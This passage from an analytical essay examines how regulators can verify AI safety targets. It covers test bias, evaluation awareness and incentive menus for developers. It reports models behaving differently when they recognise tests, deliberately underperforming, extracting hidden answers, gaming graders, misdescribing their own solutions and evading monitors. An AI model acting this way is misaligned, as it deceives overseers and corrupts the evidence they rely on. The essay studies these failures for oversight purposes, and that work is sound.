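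The paper's cautious solution is to treat every mixture of failing distributions as a failure. In the example, the two error rates would then have to add up to less than 12 percent. The mixed system would fail because its rates add up to 22 percent. A single model with 7 percent errors in each family would also fail, even though it was well within the original limits. The stricter rule excludes half of the area on the graph that used to pass.

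Singh and colleagues suggest that a regulator could instead set a limit on a weighted average. A requirement that the average error rate be below 12 percent would be enforceable in their sense, but model A would pass with an average of 11 percent while getting one in five medical questions wrong. The rule would be easier to enforce but would no longer provide the protection the regulator wanted.

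Singh and colleagues also tried their licences on software that identifies birds in photographs. In the training photographs, 95 percent of the waterbirds appeared in front of water, so an ordinary model learned to rely on the background. The researchers trained a second model to rely on it less. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the second model's licence eventually reached the cap, while the ordinary model never earned back its fee. Unlike the regulator in this experiment, a regulator of frontier AI often doesn't know what to look for and has no failing model to compare with.

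The paper lists several other limits. Its guarantees assume that each developer acts alone and rationally weighs its expected gains and losses. They concern the decision to enter a market, so they do not physically stop a reckless company. If the regulator defines failure badly, the mathematics may make a weak standard look rigorous. Charging developers for the chance to prove themselves could also favour large companies. No current AI law ties a developer's earnings to its test results, so a government would need new powers to use such licences.

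### Showing that an ability is present or absent

A single success can prove that a model has an ability. If a model writes a program that breaks into a web browser, an expert can run the program and confirm that it works. Proving that a model lacks an ability is much harder, because each failed attempt may only mean that the testers didn't find the right way to elicit it.

OpenAI encountered this difference in August 2026. Its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, has two main levels for dangerous abilities. OpenAI may not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, safeguards must also reduce the risks during development. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can plan and carry out new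 kinds of attack on well-protected targets from a general instruction.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not "rule out" that Astra had reached this level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company based this on early test results and expert opinion. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI treated its uncertainty as a reason for caution; if it had required proof of the ability before acting, it could have continued as usual while it investigated.

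By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100 percent on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work with experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

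Twenty tasks were enough to find examples of success but would be far too few to show that an ability was absent. Even if Astra had failed all of them, its true success rate on similar tasks could have been as high as 14 percent. Other experts can confirm the successes without access to the model, starting with the software's maintainers, to whom OpenAI was reporting the two new flaws.

OpenAI's next cyber model produced many more examples that outsiders could check. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that, according to OpenAI, its researchers used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated highly severe. Mozilla had begun to release fixes. OpenAI also said the model had helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.

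An outsider could verify every attack in OpenAI's evidence and still disagree about whether the model meets the definition of Critical. Mozilla can confirm that a flaw is real, but it cannot tell from the flaw how much the researchers helped the model find it. The definition also does not specify how many systems count as "many".

OpenAI also concluded in September that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for the model to be released. An outsider would find that conclusion much harder to verify than the attacks, because it is a claim about what users and the model will not do.

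The best test evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability is usually its failure at a much easier task. A model that cannot exploit a known flaw, even with hints, is unlikely to find and exploit an unknown one. This evidence disappears as models improve. Once Astra scored perfectly on the test of known flaws, that test could no longer provide reassurance, leaving only harder tests or other kinds of argument.

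### A threshold that only the developer can measure

Outsiders can at least examine a software flaw, but Anthropic has a threshold that depends almost entirely on internal data. It is reached when AI doubles the speed of the company's own research. To decide whether this has happened, Anthropic has to estimate how fast its research would have gone without its models.

The share of code written by AI can be a misleading measure of how much AI speeds up research. Suppose researchers spend 40 percent of their time writing code, and a model makes coding five times faster. A 100-hour project would then take 68 hours, so research would be about 1.5 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research would be only about 1.7 times as fast. A company could therefore report truthfully that AI writes nearly all of its code and still be below the threshold. Another company might exceed the threshold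 with a smaller share of AI-written code if its models also chose better experiments.

Outsiders can see when a company releases its models and how well they score on public tests. If scores start to rise twice as fast, AI may be speeding up the company's research, but the company may also have bought more computing power or hired more researchers. This evidence also arrives late, because a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it.

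An outsider with access to the company could check its records to see whether it had changed its method since the last estimate. The outsider could also ask for an experiment in which researchers do similar tasks either with or without the latest model, as decided at random. The difference in how long the tasks take would give an estimate of the acceleration with a known margin of error. However, such tasks might last a few days, while the threshold concerns the company's research as a whole. Researchers used to working with AI may also have become slower without it, which would make the acceleration look larger than it is.

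Suppose the experiment found that research was 1.6 times as fast, with a margin of error from 1.2 to 2.1. Anthropic could say that its best estimate was below the threshold, and a regulator could reply that the evidence did not rule out a doubling. The threshold needs a rule for this situation. Otherwise, a developer that wants to stay below the threshold benefits from running a small, noisy experiment, which is less likely to prove that it has crossed it.

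### Outcomes, abilities and processes

How much a regulator can verify depends heavily on whether the target concerns the harm itself, what a model can do, or how the developer works.

| Target | Example | What an outsider can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe per developer per year | Harm that has already happened | The chance of harm that has not happened yet |
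| Ability that must be present | The developer can shut the model down in an emergency | A demonstration | Whether it would work in a real emergency |
| Ability that must be absent | The model cannot exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software | Whether particular testers failed with particular methods | Whether better testers would succeed |
| Process | The developer monitors what its AI agents do | Records, inspections and surprise tests | How much the process reduces harm |

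An outcome target comes closest to what the public wants, and it works well for harm that is common enough to count. For catastrophes, the record of past harm is almost useless. A regulator would need about 30,000 developer-years of operation without a catastrophe to support the limit in the table. Five developers would take about 6,000 years to accumulate that record, and their models would have to stay equally safe throughout.

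A regulator can check a target for a model's abilities before anyone is hurt, though the easiest ability to measure may not be the one that matters. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold of intelligence. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports that the company suggested perplexity as the closest thing to an IQ score for a model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. A regulator with access to the model could calculate it precisely on a secret set of documents. But two models with the same perplexity might differ greatly in how well they can hack or how willing they are to follow instructions. OpenAI accepts that measures of intelligence do not guarantee that people can control a system,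 and it wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can monitor their models well enough.

Monitoring is a process, and an inspector can test parts of it directly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20 percent extra computing, which gives a developer under pressure a reason to cut back. An inspector could check the company's records to see whether it is using that extra computing, or secretly plant forbidden actions and count how many the monitor stops. If it stopped 300 out of 300, the inspector could be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than about 1 in 100 actions of the same kind. That figure would not cover actions a model had deliberately disguised to get past the monitor.

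## What biases a test when the developer supplies the system and the expertise?

Running more tests reduces random error but not bias. If testers use a method that brings out only half of a model's hacking ability, 30,000 tests will give them a very precise estimate of that half. When the developer supplies the model and most of the expertise, bias can enter at every step, from choosing the test to publishing the result.

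Whether a bias favors the developer depends on whether the target requires a low or a high score. A target for hacking ability requires a low score, while a target for refusing harmful requests requires a high one. Anything that lowers all scores therefore makes the first target easier to meet and the second harder.

### Who picks the test and writes the questions

Developers often choose the tests that the rest of the industry uses. In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real software projects, which soon became a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) warned that the problems were increasingly turning up in models' training data and recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026.

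OpenAI gave technical reasons each time, and they seem sound. But a company that has already run its model on a dozen tests knows which one gives the most favorable result, and can make a pass more likely by recommending that test. It has even more freedom if it decides what a score means after seeing it. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thinks that Anthropic usually makes good decisions about its thresholds, but complains that the company did not say clearly what higher score on its biology tests would have triggered the next threshold.

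The questions themselves can also be faulty. SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks, in which a model must change a program and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI checked these tasks in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, using an automatic filter that flagged 286 as possibly broken. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher reviewed their findings and judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4 percent of the public tasks. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review put the number at 249, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30 percent. Neither review covered the 445 unflagged tasks, so the true share may be higher.

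Most of the flaws lower scores. Some hidden tests reject correct programs over details missing from the task description, and some instructions are misleading or leave out requirements. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post by someone who audited the whole set, estimates that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks are unsolvable for reasons like these. Other flaws raise scores, because the hidden tests check too little and let unfinished work pass. The engineers chose this as the main flaw in 9.4 percent of all tasks, and the agents in only 4.1 percent.

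These biases do not simply cancel out. The pass rate of frontier models rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. At 80.3 percent, a model passes about 587 tasks, but the agents counted only 531 sound ones, so at least 56 of its passes came from broken tasks. Weak hidden tests account for at most about 30 of those. In the rest, the model probably guessed or remembered requirements it hadn't been given. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

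### Which model the developer submits

A developer usually has several versions of a model by the end of training, and it can submit the one that suits the test. The best evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and that companies did not have to publish the scores of versions they abandoned.

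The researchers, most of whom worked for Meta's competitor Cohere, then tried this themselves by submitting two versions of a Cohere model that had both looked like good candidates for release in internal tests. One scored 1,059 and the other 1,097, and nine models from other companies and laboratories ranked between them. The margins of error overlapped, so some of the gap may have been luck. But to the extent that the gap was real, a company could gain many places by submitting whichever version Arena's users preferred.

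Customers also had no guarantee that they would get the version on the leaderboard. Arena has since tightened its rules for models listed before their public release. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the developer must confirm in writing that the model it submits is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Developers may still test several private versions first.

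A mismatch between the tested model and the released one can also make a test stricter. According to thezvi, when the nonprofit METR assessed how much Anthropic's models speed up the company's research, it received an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic later released. If the stronger version had been safe enough, the weaker one would probably have been too. When testing for dangerous abilities, a regulator should therefore worry mainly about a developer submitting a weaker model than the one it deploys.

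### How hard the testers try

When the target is that a system lacks a dangerous ability, low effort in elicitation favours the developer. This can happen without cheating, for example if an outside group runs out of time.

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes how little time outside evaluators get. SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to examine OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in five business days but got only four. It had already reduced the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

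Deliberate underperformance, like low effort, produces a score below the model's real ability. A developer could train or configure a model to do badly on a particular test, or a model could hold back because it has learned that a high score leads to restrictions. A regulator that sees only a low score cannot tell either case from a real lack of ability. Both are also hard to distinguish from an honest failure to elicit what the model can do, so a rule that punishes only deliberate underperformance would be hard to enforce.

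### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters to a regulator only if the model then behaves differently. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference as the rate of a behaviour in test-like settings minus its rate in ordinary use. Suppose the limit on deception is 10 percent and a model deceives people in 5 percent of tests. If recognising the test lowers its rate by 20 percentage points, the model deceives people 25 percent of the time in ordinary use, but the regulator passes it.

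A regulator cannot detect a gap between a model's behavior in tests and in real use by averaging more results. If half of the sample comes from each setting, a model that behaves well in every test and badly in every real case scores 50 percent, the same as a model that behaves well half the time in both. The regulator has to score the two settings separately and compare them, but before a release it has no record of ordinary use.

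Many people expect models to behave better when they know they are being watched, and some evidence supports this. In *SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous tasks in which its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39 percent of the other hazardous tasks. The tasks that aroused suspicion may have differed in other ways, though, and suspicion did not always lead to caution. In one case, a model considered that refusing might be right, but concluded that the test probably called for doing the hazardous task, and did it.

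*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that changed only what the model knew. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was told in one sentence that it was in a benchmark, it took a forbidden shortcut in 7 percent of attempts, compared with 34 percent without that sentence. The rate for the previous model, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, falling from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days and used a single test environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

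OpenAI found the opposite in a study reported in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Its researchers tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, the company's programming tool. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 percent of the test cases and in 5 to 24 percent of the real ones.

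The models' success rate depended heavily on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 percent when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. A regulator using this test would have judged the models less safe than they were. The researchers caution that they could only approximately match test cases to real ones.

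The direction of this bias is not known in advance. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier work in which the size and direction of the effect varied from model to model. It also cites another study that found little effect on the answers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

Models are recognizing tests more often. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the report it published with the model, describes audits in which an investigator used tools that read the model's internal states. In 43 percent of the transcripts, the readings linked the model's belief that it was being tested to a concrete choice it made, up from 32 percent for Claude Opus 5, an earlier model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives almost no indication of whether those choices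 made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. A regulator would need to know both to correct the score.

Reading what a model writes is not enough to tell whether it has recognised a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic found internal signs of recognition in about 26 percent of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16 percent of cases in a destructive-coding test, but in under 1 percent of real conversations that users had agreed to share. They also discuss an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, trained models against covert misbehaviour. The training reduced such misbehaviour in tests but also made the models more aware of their situation. When the researchers suppressed that awareness, covert misbehaviour rose, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from models recognising the test.

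### How the answers are scored

In June 2026, one scoring decision changed a test result more than twentyfold. METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model can complete half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

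| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If a regulator required extra safeguards above 40 hours, Sol would need them under two of these scoring rules but not under the first. There is a case for each rule. Counting the attempt as a failure makes sense in a test of programming, because a model that finds the answer key has not shown that it can write the program. But a regulator worried about cyberattacks would want to know that the model can get round restrictions. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

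METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Because its own test gave an unclear result, METR relied partly on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, Sol's developer, to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

A rule on how to score cheating also affects some companies much more than others. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports tests by the startup Gray Swan in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited gaps in the scoring 0.8 percent of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8 percent of the time. On tasks like these, counting cheating as success would hardly change Astra's score but could greatly increase Gemini's.

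Markers can also be too trusting. Claude Fable 5.2 seemed almost never to cheat on peralice's own benchmark, and when the automatic graders flagged an answer, peralice at first assumed that the graders were wrong. A closer look showed that the model's descriptions of its solutions gave slightly different numbers from its code, and a marker who relied on those descriptions would have scored the model as honest.

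### Which results reach the regulator

Even when a test has no other flaws, a developer can bias the result by running it many times and reporting only the best score. The Cohere team tried the simplest version of this on Chatbot Arena by submitting two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models scored between them. The difference was due to chance, but a company that could publish just one of the scores would pick the higher one.

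The advantage grows with the number of attempts. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If a company submitted 27 identical copies with margins of that size, the highest score would be about 20 points above the model's true score on average.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, puts the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It adds that the advantage disappears as new users vote on the released model, and that the two copies' margins of error overlapped. These are fair points about Arena, which keeps collecting votes, but a safety test usually ends before the release, so no later results can correct a lucky score. LMArena is also right that private testing helps companies find their best models, but a regulator needs to know how many were tried.

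A developer can also influence what outsiders publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on Sol. METR had an informal understanding that these staff would check only for confidential information, and METR reports that it did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that published information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld bad findings.

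### Bias on the regulator's side

A regulator that lacks expertise has to get it from others, who may have an interest in the result. Suppose the largest developers help to write a testing standard, and it requires a permanent team of 50 attackers because they all have one. A small company with a safer model but only ten attackers would fail, while the large companies would pass even if they all shared a weakness that the standard ignored. This could happen without bad faith, since people naturally regard their own practice as reasonable.

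Evaluators can do the same when they write their own standards. AEF-1, the standard that recommends 20 days, comes from an association of evaluators. Its employment question covers only staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that this misses people who have just left a company or are discussing a job there. He cites an assessment of Anthropic that recorded "No" although one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. California now proposes to license private organisations to turn its standards into tests, which could give choices like this legal force.

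Relying on the developer's tools creates a less visible bias. METR tested Sol through OpenAI's own interface, using OpenAI's guide to setting up Codex for outside assessors. The guide probably helped METR elicit more of Sol's capabilities. But if a guide like this leaves out the most effective setup, the developer and the evaluator will get the same low score, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

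Funding and access can also give the industry influence over a public body. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* raises both concerns about proposals for an American testing body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees stockbrokers. The proposals assume that AI companies would pay for the body and leave open whether it would have a right to examine their models without permission.

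Political pressure can bias a test toward passing or failing a model. A government that wants its companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals may give its testers one week instead of four. After a disaster, officials may fear being blamed for an approval more than for a delay, and fail models that are safe enough. A law that fixes the length of the test and requires the regulator to publish its reasons would make both kinds of pressure easier to resist and to notice from outside.

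### What the remedies cost

Each of the main remedies reduces one or two of these biases, and most of them create some new difficulty.

| Remedy | Bias it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Secret questions | Training on the test | Outsiders cannot check the questions for mistakes |
| Independent elicitation | Low effort by the developer | Weeks of delay and scarce experts |
| A scoring rule fixed in advance | Choosing the most flattering score | A bad rule stays in force |
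| Matching the tested and deployed models | Submitting a special version | New tests after every major change |
| Reporting every attempt | Publishing only the best result | Developers may test less |
| Access beyond queries | Missing signs of evaluation awareness or hidden failures | Risks to security and trade secrets |

Secret questions may not stay secret if testers send them to the developer's own computers. Singh and colleagues found that companies that connect their models directly to Chatbot Arena can collect every request users send to those models. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's additional training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result does not carry over to Arena itself. But it is directly relevant to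 a regulator that reuses a fixed set of questions. Testing on computers that the developer cannot monitor would help, but then the developer must trust someone else to protect its model.

Independent elicitation works badly if the outsiders are less skilled than the developer, because the low scores they get from the system will look like evidence of safety. A regulator can avoid this by having both teams test the system and using the higher score for each dangerous ability. The developer would still have little reason to beat the outsiders' score, so its own test records would be worth inspecting.

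METR already had a standard scoring rule when it tested Sol, so it couldn't pick a convenient number afterwards, but the number it got was still unreliable. A regulator could require the result under each reasonable rule and decide beforehand which rule's result triggers action. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to set measures and criteria themselves instead of only checking those a company has chosen. This takes the choice away from the developer, but the auditors then need enough knowledge to choose well.

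A regulator could check that the deployed model is the one that was tested by comparing digital fingerprints of their weights. The fingerprints would not cover the filters, instructions and tools around the model, which a company may change every week. Repeating a small part of the test on the public service would catch some of these changes. Reporting every attempt is simpler, and Singh and colleagues recommend it for Arena, along with a limit of, for example, three private versions at once. But a regulator can count only the attempts it knows about, and a developer can run most public tests privately.

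Testers with access beyond queries can see a model's reasoning, internal states, training records and behaviour in real use, as well as its answers. OpenAI needed records from Codex to discover that its warnings test made models look worse. METR received Sol's unedited reasoning, but wrote that only deep access to internal systems could show whether models were learning to evade the company's monitoring. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, and auditors could rule out significant deception by the audited company only at the highest level. They judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

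Even together, these remedies would not remove evaluation awareness, because a model may recognise an honest, independent test as easily as a biased one. They also cannot prove that the best elicitation so far is the best possible. A regulator can allow for both problems by adding a safety margin. For common behaviour, it can check the margin after release by comparing test results with real use. When the test measures a model's ability to help build a biological weapon, the regulator cannot wait for real cases to show that the margin was too small.

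## Can incentives make developers reveal what they know?

Even after good tests, a regulator knows less than the developer. Asking the developer does not help much, because a company with a risky model gains by calling it safe. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied an approach in which the regulator offers companies a menu of terms, designed so that each kind of company does best by picking the option meant for it. The regulator can then infer from a company's choice what the company would not have admitted.

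### Paying for an honest answer

*Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) studies how to regulate a monopoly when only the company knows its costs. The company reports its costs, and the regulator uses the report to set the company's price and subsidy. The paper derives terms under which the company never makes a loss and never gains by lying.

Suppose a government wants ten pumping stations from a region's only water company. Each costs $6 million to build if the ground is easy to dig and $10 million if it is hard, and only the company knows which. It would accept $100 million for all ten in either case, but on easy ground it would make a profit of $40 million. The government could instead offer two contracts:

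| | Five stations for $50 million | Ten stations for $81 million |
|---|---|---|
| Easy ground | $20 million profit | $21 million profit |
| Hard ground | No profit or loss | $19 million loss |

The company now picks ten stations if the ground is easy and five if it is hard, so the government learns which it is without drilling. But the government gets only five stations if the ground is hard, and the company keeps $21 million if the ground is easy. The company could have made $20 million by pretending that easy ground was hard, so the honest choice has to pay at least that much. Economists call this gain an information rent. The government could reduce it to about $12 million by changing the first contract to three stations for $30 million, but it would then get two fewer stations when the ground is hard.

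Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole added hidden action to this problem in 1986. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014) explains their model, in which the regulator sees what a company spent but can't tell whether low spending came from hard work or favourable conditions. The best menu of contracts ranges from a fixed price, which lets the company keep every dollar it saves, to contracts that repay part of its costs. The most efficient companies choose the fixed price, while the others choose partial repayment and make less effort to cut costs.

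Some American regulators have offered companies a choice between a price cap and having their costs repaid. Telephone companies under price caps have on average charged less and earned more than those whose prices followed their costs, although the Academy warns that efficient companies may simply be more likely to choose caps.

Regulators cannot read an AI model's safety in a company's accounts the way telephone regulators can read costs. Safety is more like product quality that buyers cannot judge before they pay. The Academy notes that a fixed price encourages a company to save money by lowering such quality. An AI regulator would therefore need a menu that depends on harm, or on evidence of safety, instead of costs.

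### Fryer's two tracks

In March 2026, the Harvard economist Roland Fryer applied this reasoning to AI in *The Economics of Regulating AI*. He thinks current rules can backfire. Companies he works with feared legal trouble and dropped hiring algorithms that he considers more meritocratic than human judgement alone.

Under his proposal, a developer would choose between two tracks. On Track A, it opens its records to a certified auditor in return for lighter rules, and pays a heavy penalty if the audit finds it unsafe. On Track B, it keeps its records closed but accepts strict liability, which means paying for any harm its system causes even if it was not careless. (The licences that Singh, Rodemann and colleagues proposed are also a menu, but one based on test results.)

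An example with invented numbers shows how the tracks could separate careful firms from risky ones. Suppose a careful firm's system causes $10 million of harm a year and a risky firm's causes $100 million, in a steady stream of small losses such as frauds. Track A costs $5 million, plus a $200 million penalty if the auditor finds the firm unsafe. If the auditor catches 80 percent of risky firms, a risky firm can expect to pay $165 million on Track A (5 + 0.8 × 200). It would pay only $100 million on Track B, so it chooses Track B. The careful firm would pay $5 million on Track A and $10 million on Track B, so it chooses Track A and opens its records.

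The careful firm's saving of 5 is its information rent. The firm also pays nothing toward the 10 of harm it still causes, so unless the law provides some compensation, its victims bear part of the cost of getting it to cooperate.

The menu also rewards improvement. A risky firm that became careful would pay 5 instead of 100, so it would be willing to spend up to 95 on safety work that prevents 90 of harm. The regulator would not have to watch the work if the audit could detect the result.

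However, the separation depends heavily on the accuracy of the audit:

| Audit | Careful firm pays on A / B | Risky firm pays on A / B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of risky firms, no false alarms | 5 / 10 | 165 / 100 | Firms separate |
| Catches 40% of risky firms, no false alarms | 5 / 10 | 85 / 100 | Both choose A |
| Catches 80% of risky firms, 5% false alarms | 15 / 10 | 165 / 100 | Both choose B |

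The risky firm moves to Track A once the detection rate falls below 47.5 percent, and the careful firm leaves Track A once the false-alarm rate exceeds 2.5 percent. Both limits depend on the penalty. The detection rate times the penalty must be more than 95 to keep risky firms off Track A, and the false-alarm rate times the penalty must be less than 5 to keep careful firms on it. The audit must therefore be more than 19 times as likely to flag a risky firm as a careful one, whatever the penalty. Checking this would require trying the audit on firms already known to be safe or unsafe, and there are few such firms in frontier AI.

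Firms may also pick a track for reasons unrelated to safety. If a careful firm would lose more than 5 in trade secrets by opening its records, it will choose Track B, where the regulator cannot distinguish it from a risky firm.

Even if the tracks separate firms perfectly, the regulator has promised not to look at the records of the Track B firms, which it now knows are risky. If it inspects them anyway, other firms will expect the same treatment and stop revealing themselves. The Academy describes a similar problem in ordinary regulation, where a company that expects the regulator to tighten its price cap as soon as its costs fall may decide not to invest in cutting them. In the Laffont–Tirole model, a regulator that could bind itself would do best to offer the same menu again and ignore what it had learned. That might be tolerable when the issue is a water company's profits, but it would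 be reckless when a developer's choice suggested that its model could help someone start a pandemic.

### Developers that are wrong about their own models

So far, each firm has known whether it is careful or risky, but a menu can also work when the firm knows less. *Optimal Regulation of Research and Development Under Imperfect Information* (Sappington, 1981) derives the best policy for a firm that is unsure about its own technology but still knows more than the regulator.

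Uncertainty does change which track a firm chooses, though. Suppose a firm is 80 percent sure that it is careful. With the accurate audit, it would expect to pay 37 on Track A and 28 on Track B, so it would choose Track B and keep its records closed. Only a firm at least 93 percent sure that it was careful would choose the audit, so less certain firms would avoid an outside examination even though they might benefit most from one.

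The menu does give such a firm a reason to investigate itself. Learning its type before choosing would cut its expected payment from 28 to 24, so it would spend up to 4 to find out. This partly offsets the temptation not to look for problems that a developer might have to report.

A developer's choice reveals only how risky it believes it is, which is a problem if it is overconfident. A risky firm that sincerely thought itself careful would choose Track A, where the auditor would have a good chance of catching the mistake, whereas under liability alone nobody would check.

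*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models this kind of disagreement. A single developer can release its product to everyone at once or try it on a limited group first (beta testing). It then decides whether to release the product widely or withdraw it. The developer is at least as optimistic about the risks as the regulator, who cannot observe how optimistic the developer is.

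They first consider a tax equal to the harm a product actually causes, which works like strict liability. If the developer and the regulator agree about the risks, this tax leads the developer to make the right decisions. But suppose a product would earn $50 million and might cause a $1 billion disaster. The regulator thinks the chance of disaster is 10 percent, and the developer thinks it is 1 percent. The developer expects to pay $10 million in damages and keep $40 million, so it releases the product. The regulator expects the release to cause a net loss of $50 million. Liability does little to deter a developer from causing harm it does not expect.

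The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. This works for the final decision, because the regulator can tax away all the revenue from a product it considers too dangerous. It works less well for the beta test, because the developer and the regulator also disagree about how many people should take part.

For example, suppose the chance that a test shows whether a product is safe rises with the square root of the number of participants. A test on a million people is certain to give an answer, and a test on 250,000 has a 50 percent chance. The answer is worth $40 million, and the regulator expects the test to cause $100 of net harm per participant. By the regulator's estimate, the best test has 40,000 participants and a 20 percent chance of giving an answer. A developer that expected only $40 of net harm per participant would want 250,000 participants.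 The regulator would expect that larger test to produce information worth $20 million and cause $25 million of harm.

The tax would have to depend on the developer's beliefs to correct its choice exactly. But a developer that knew this would overstate its pessimism to pay less. A single tax rate for all developers would suit only the average one, and the most optimistic would still test on too many people.

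Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose mandatory testing followed by regulatory approval. The regulator allows immediate release if it considers the risk low. Otherwise, it limits the size of the beta test, looks at the results, and either approves the product or orders its withdrawal. The regulator does not need to know the developer's beliefs, because every developer in the model wants a test at least as large as the limit.

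This proposal does not include liability. The 2023 version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Teles, Guerreiro and Rebelo), concluded that neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval was enough, and recommended combining mandatory testing with liability when testing is cheap. The best policy evidently depends on details of the model. The 2026 version still finds that liability works well if developers know much more than the regulator, the two sides roughly agree about the risks, and courts can make developers pay.

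Baron and Myerson's menu gets the company to reveal what it already knows, whereas a beta test produces information that neither side had. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example. But Anthropic chose to restrict that release itself, and in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a developer left to itself will usually be less cautious than the regulator would like.

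Like other tests, a beta test on 40,000 people could easily miss rare dangers, such as the one user in a million who would try to build a weapon with the model. The second stage also works only if the developer can withdraw the product, which it cannot do once people have downloaded the model's weights. If the release would make the weights downloadable, the regulator has to allow or forbid it based on what it already expects.

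### Harm that a developer cannot pay for

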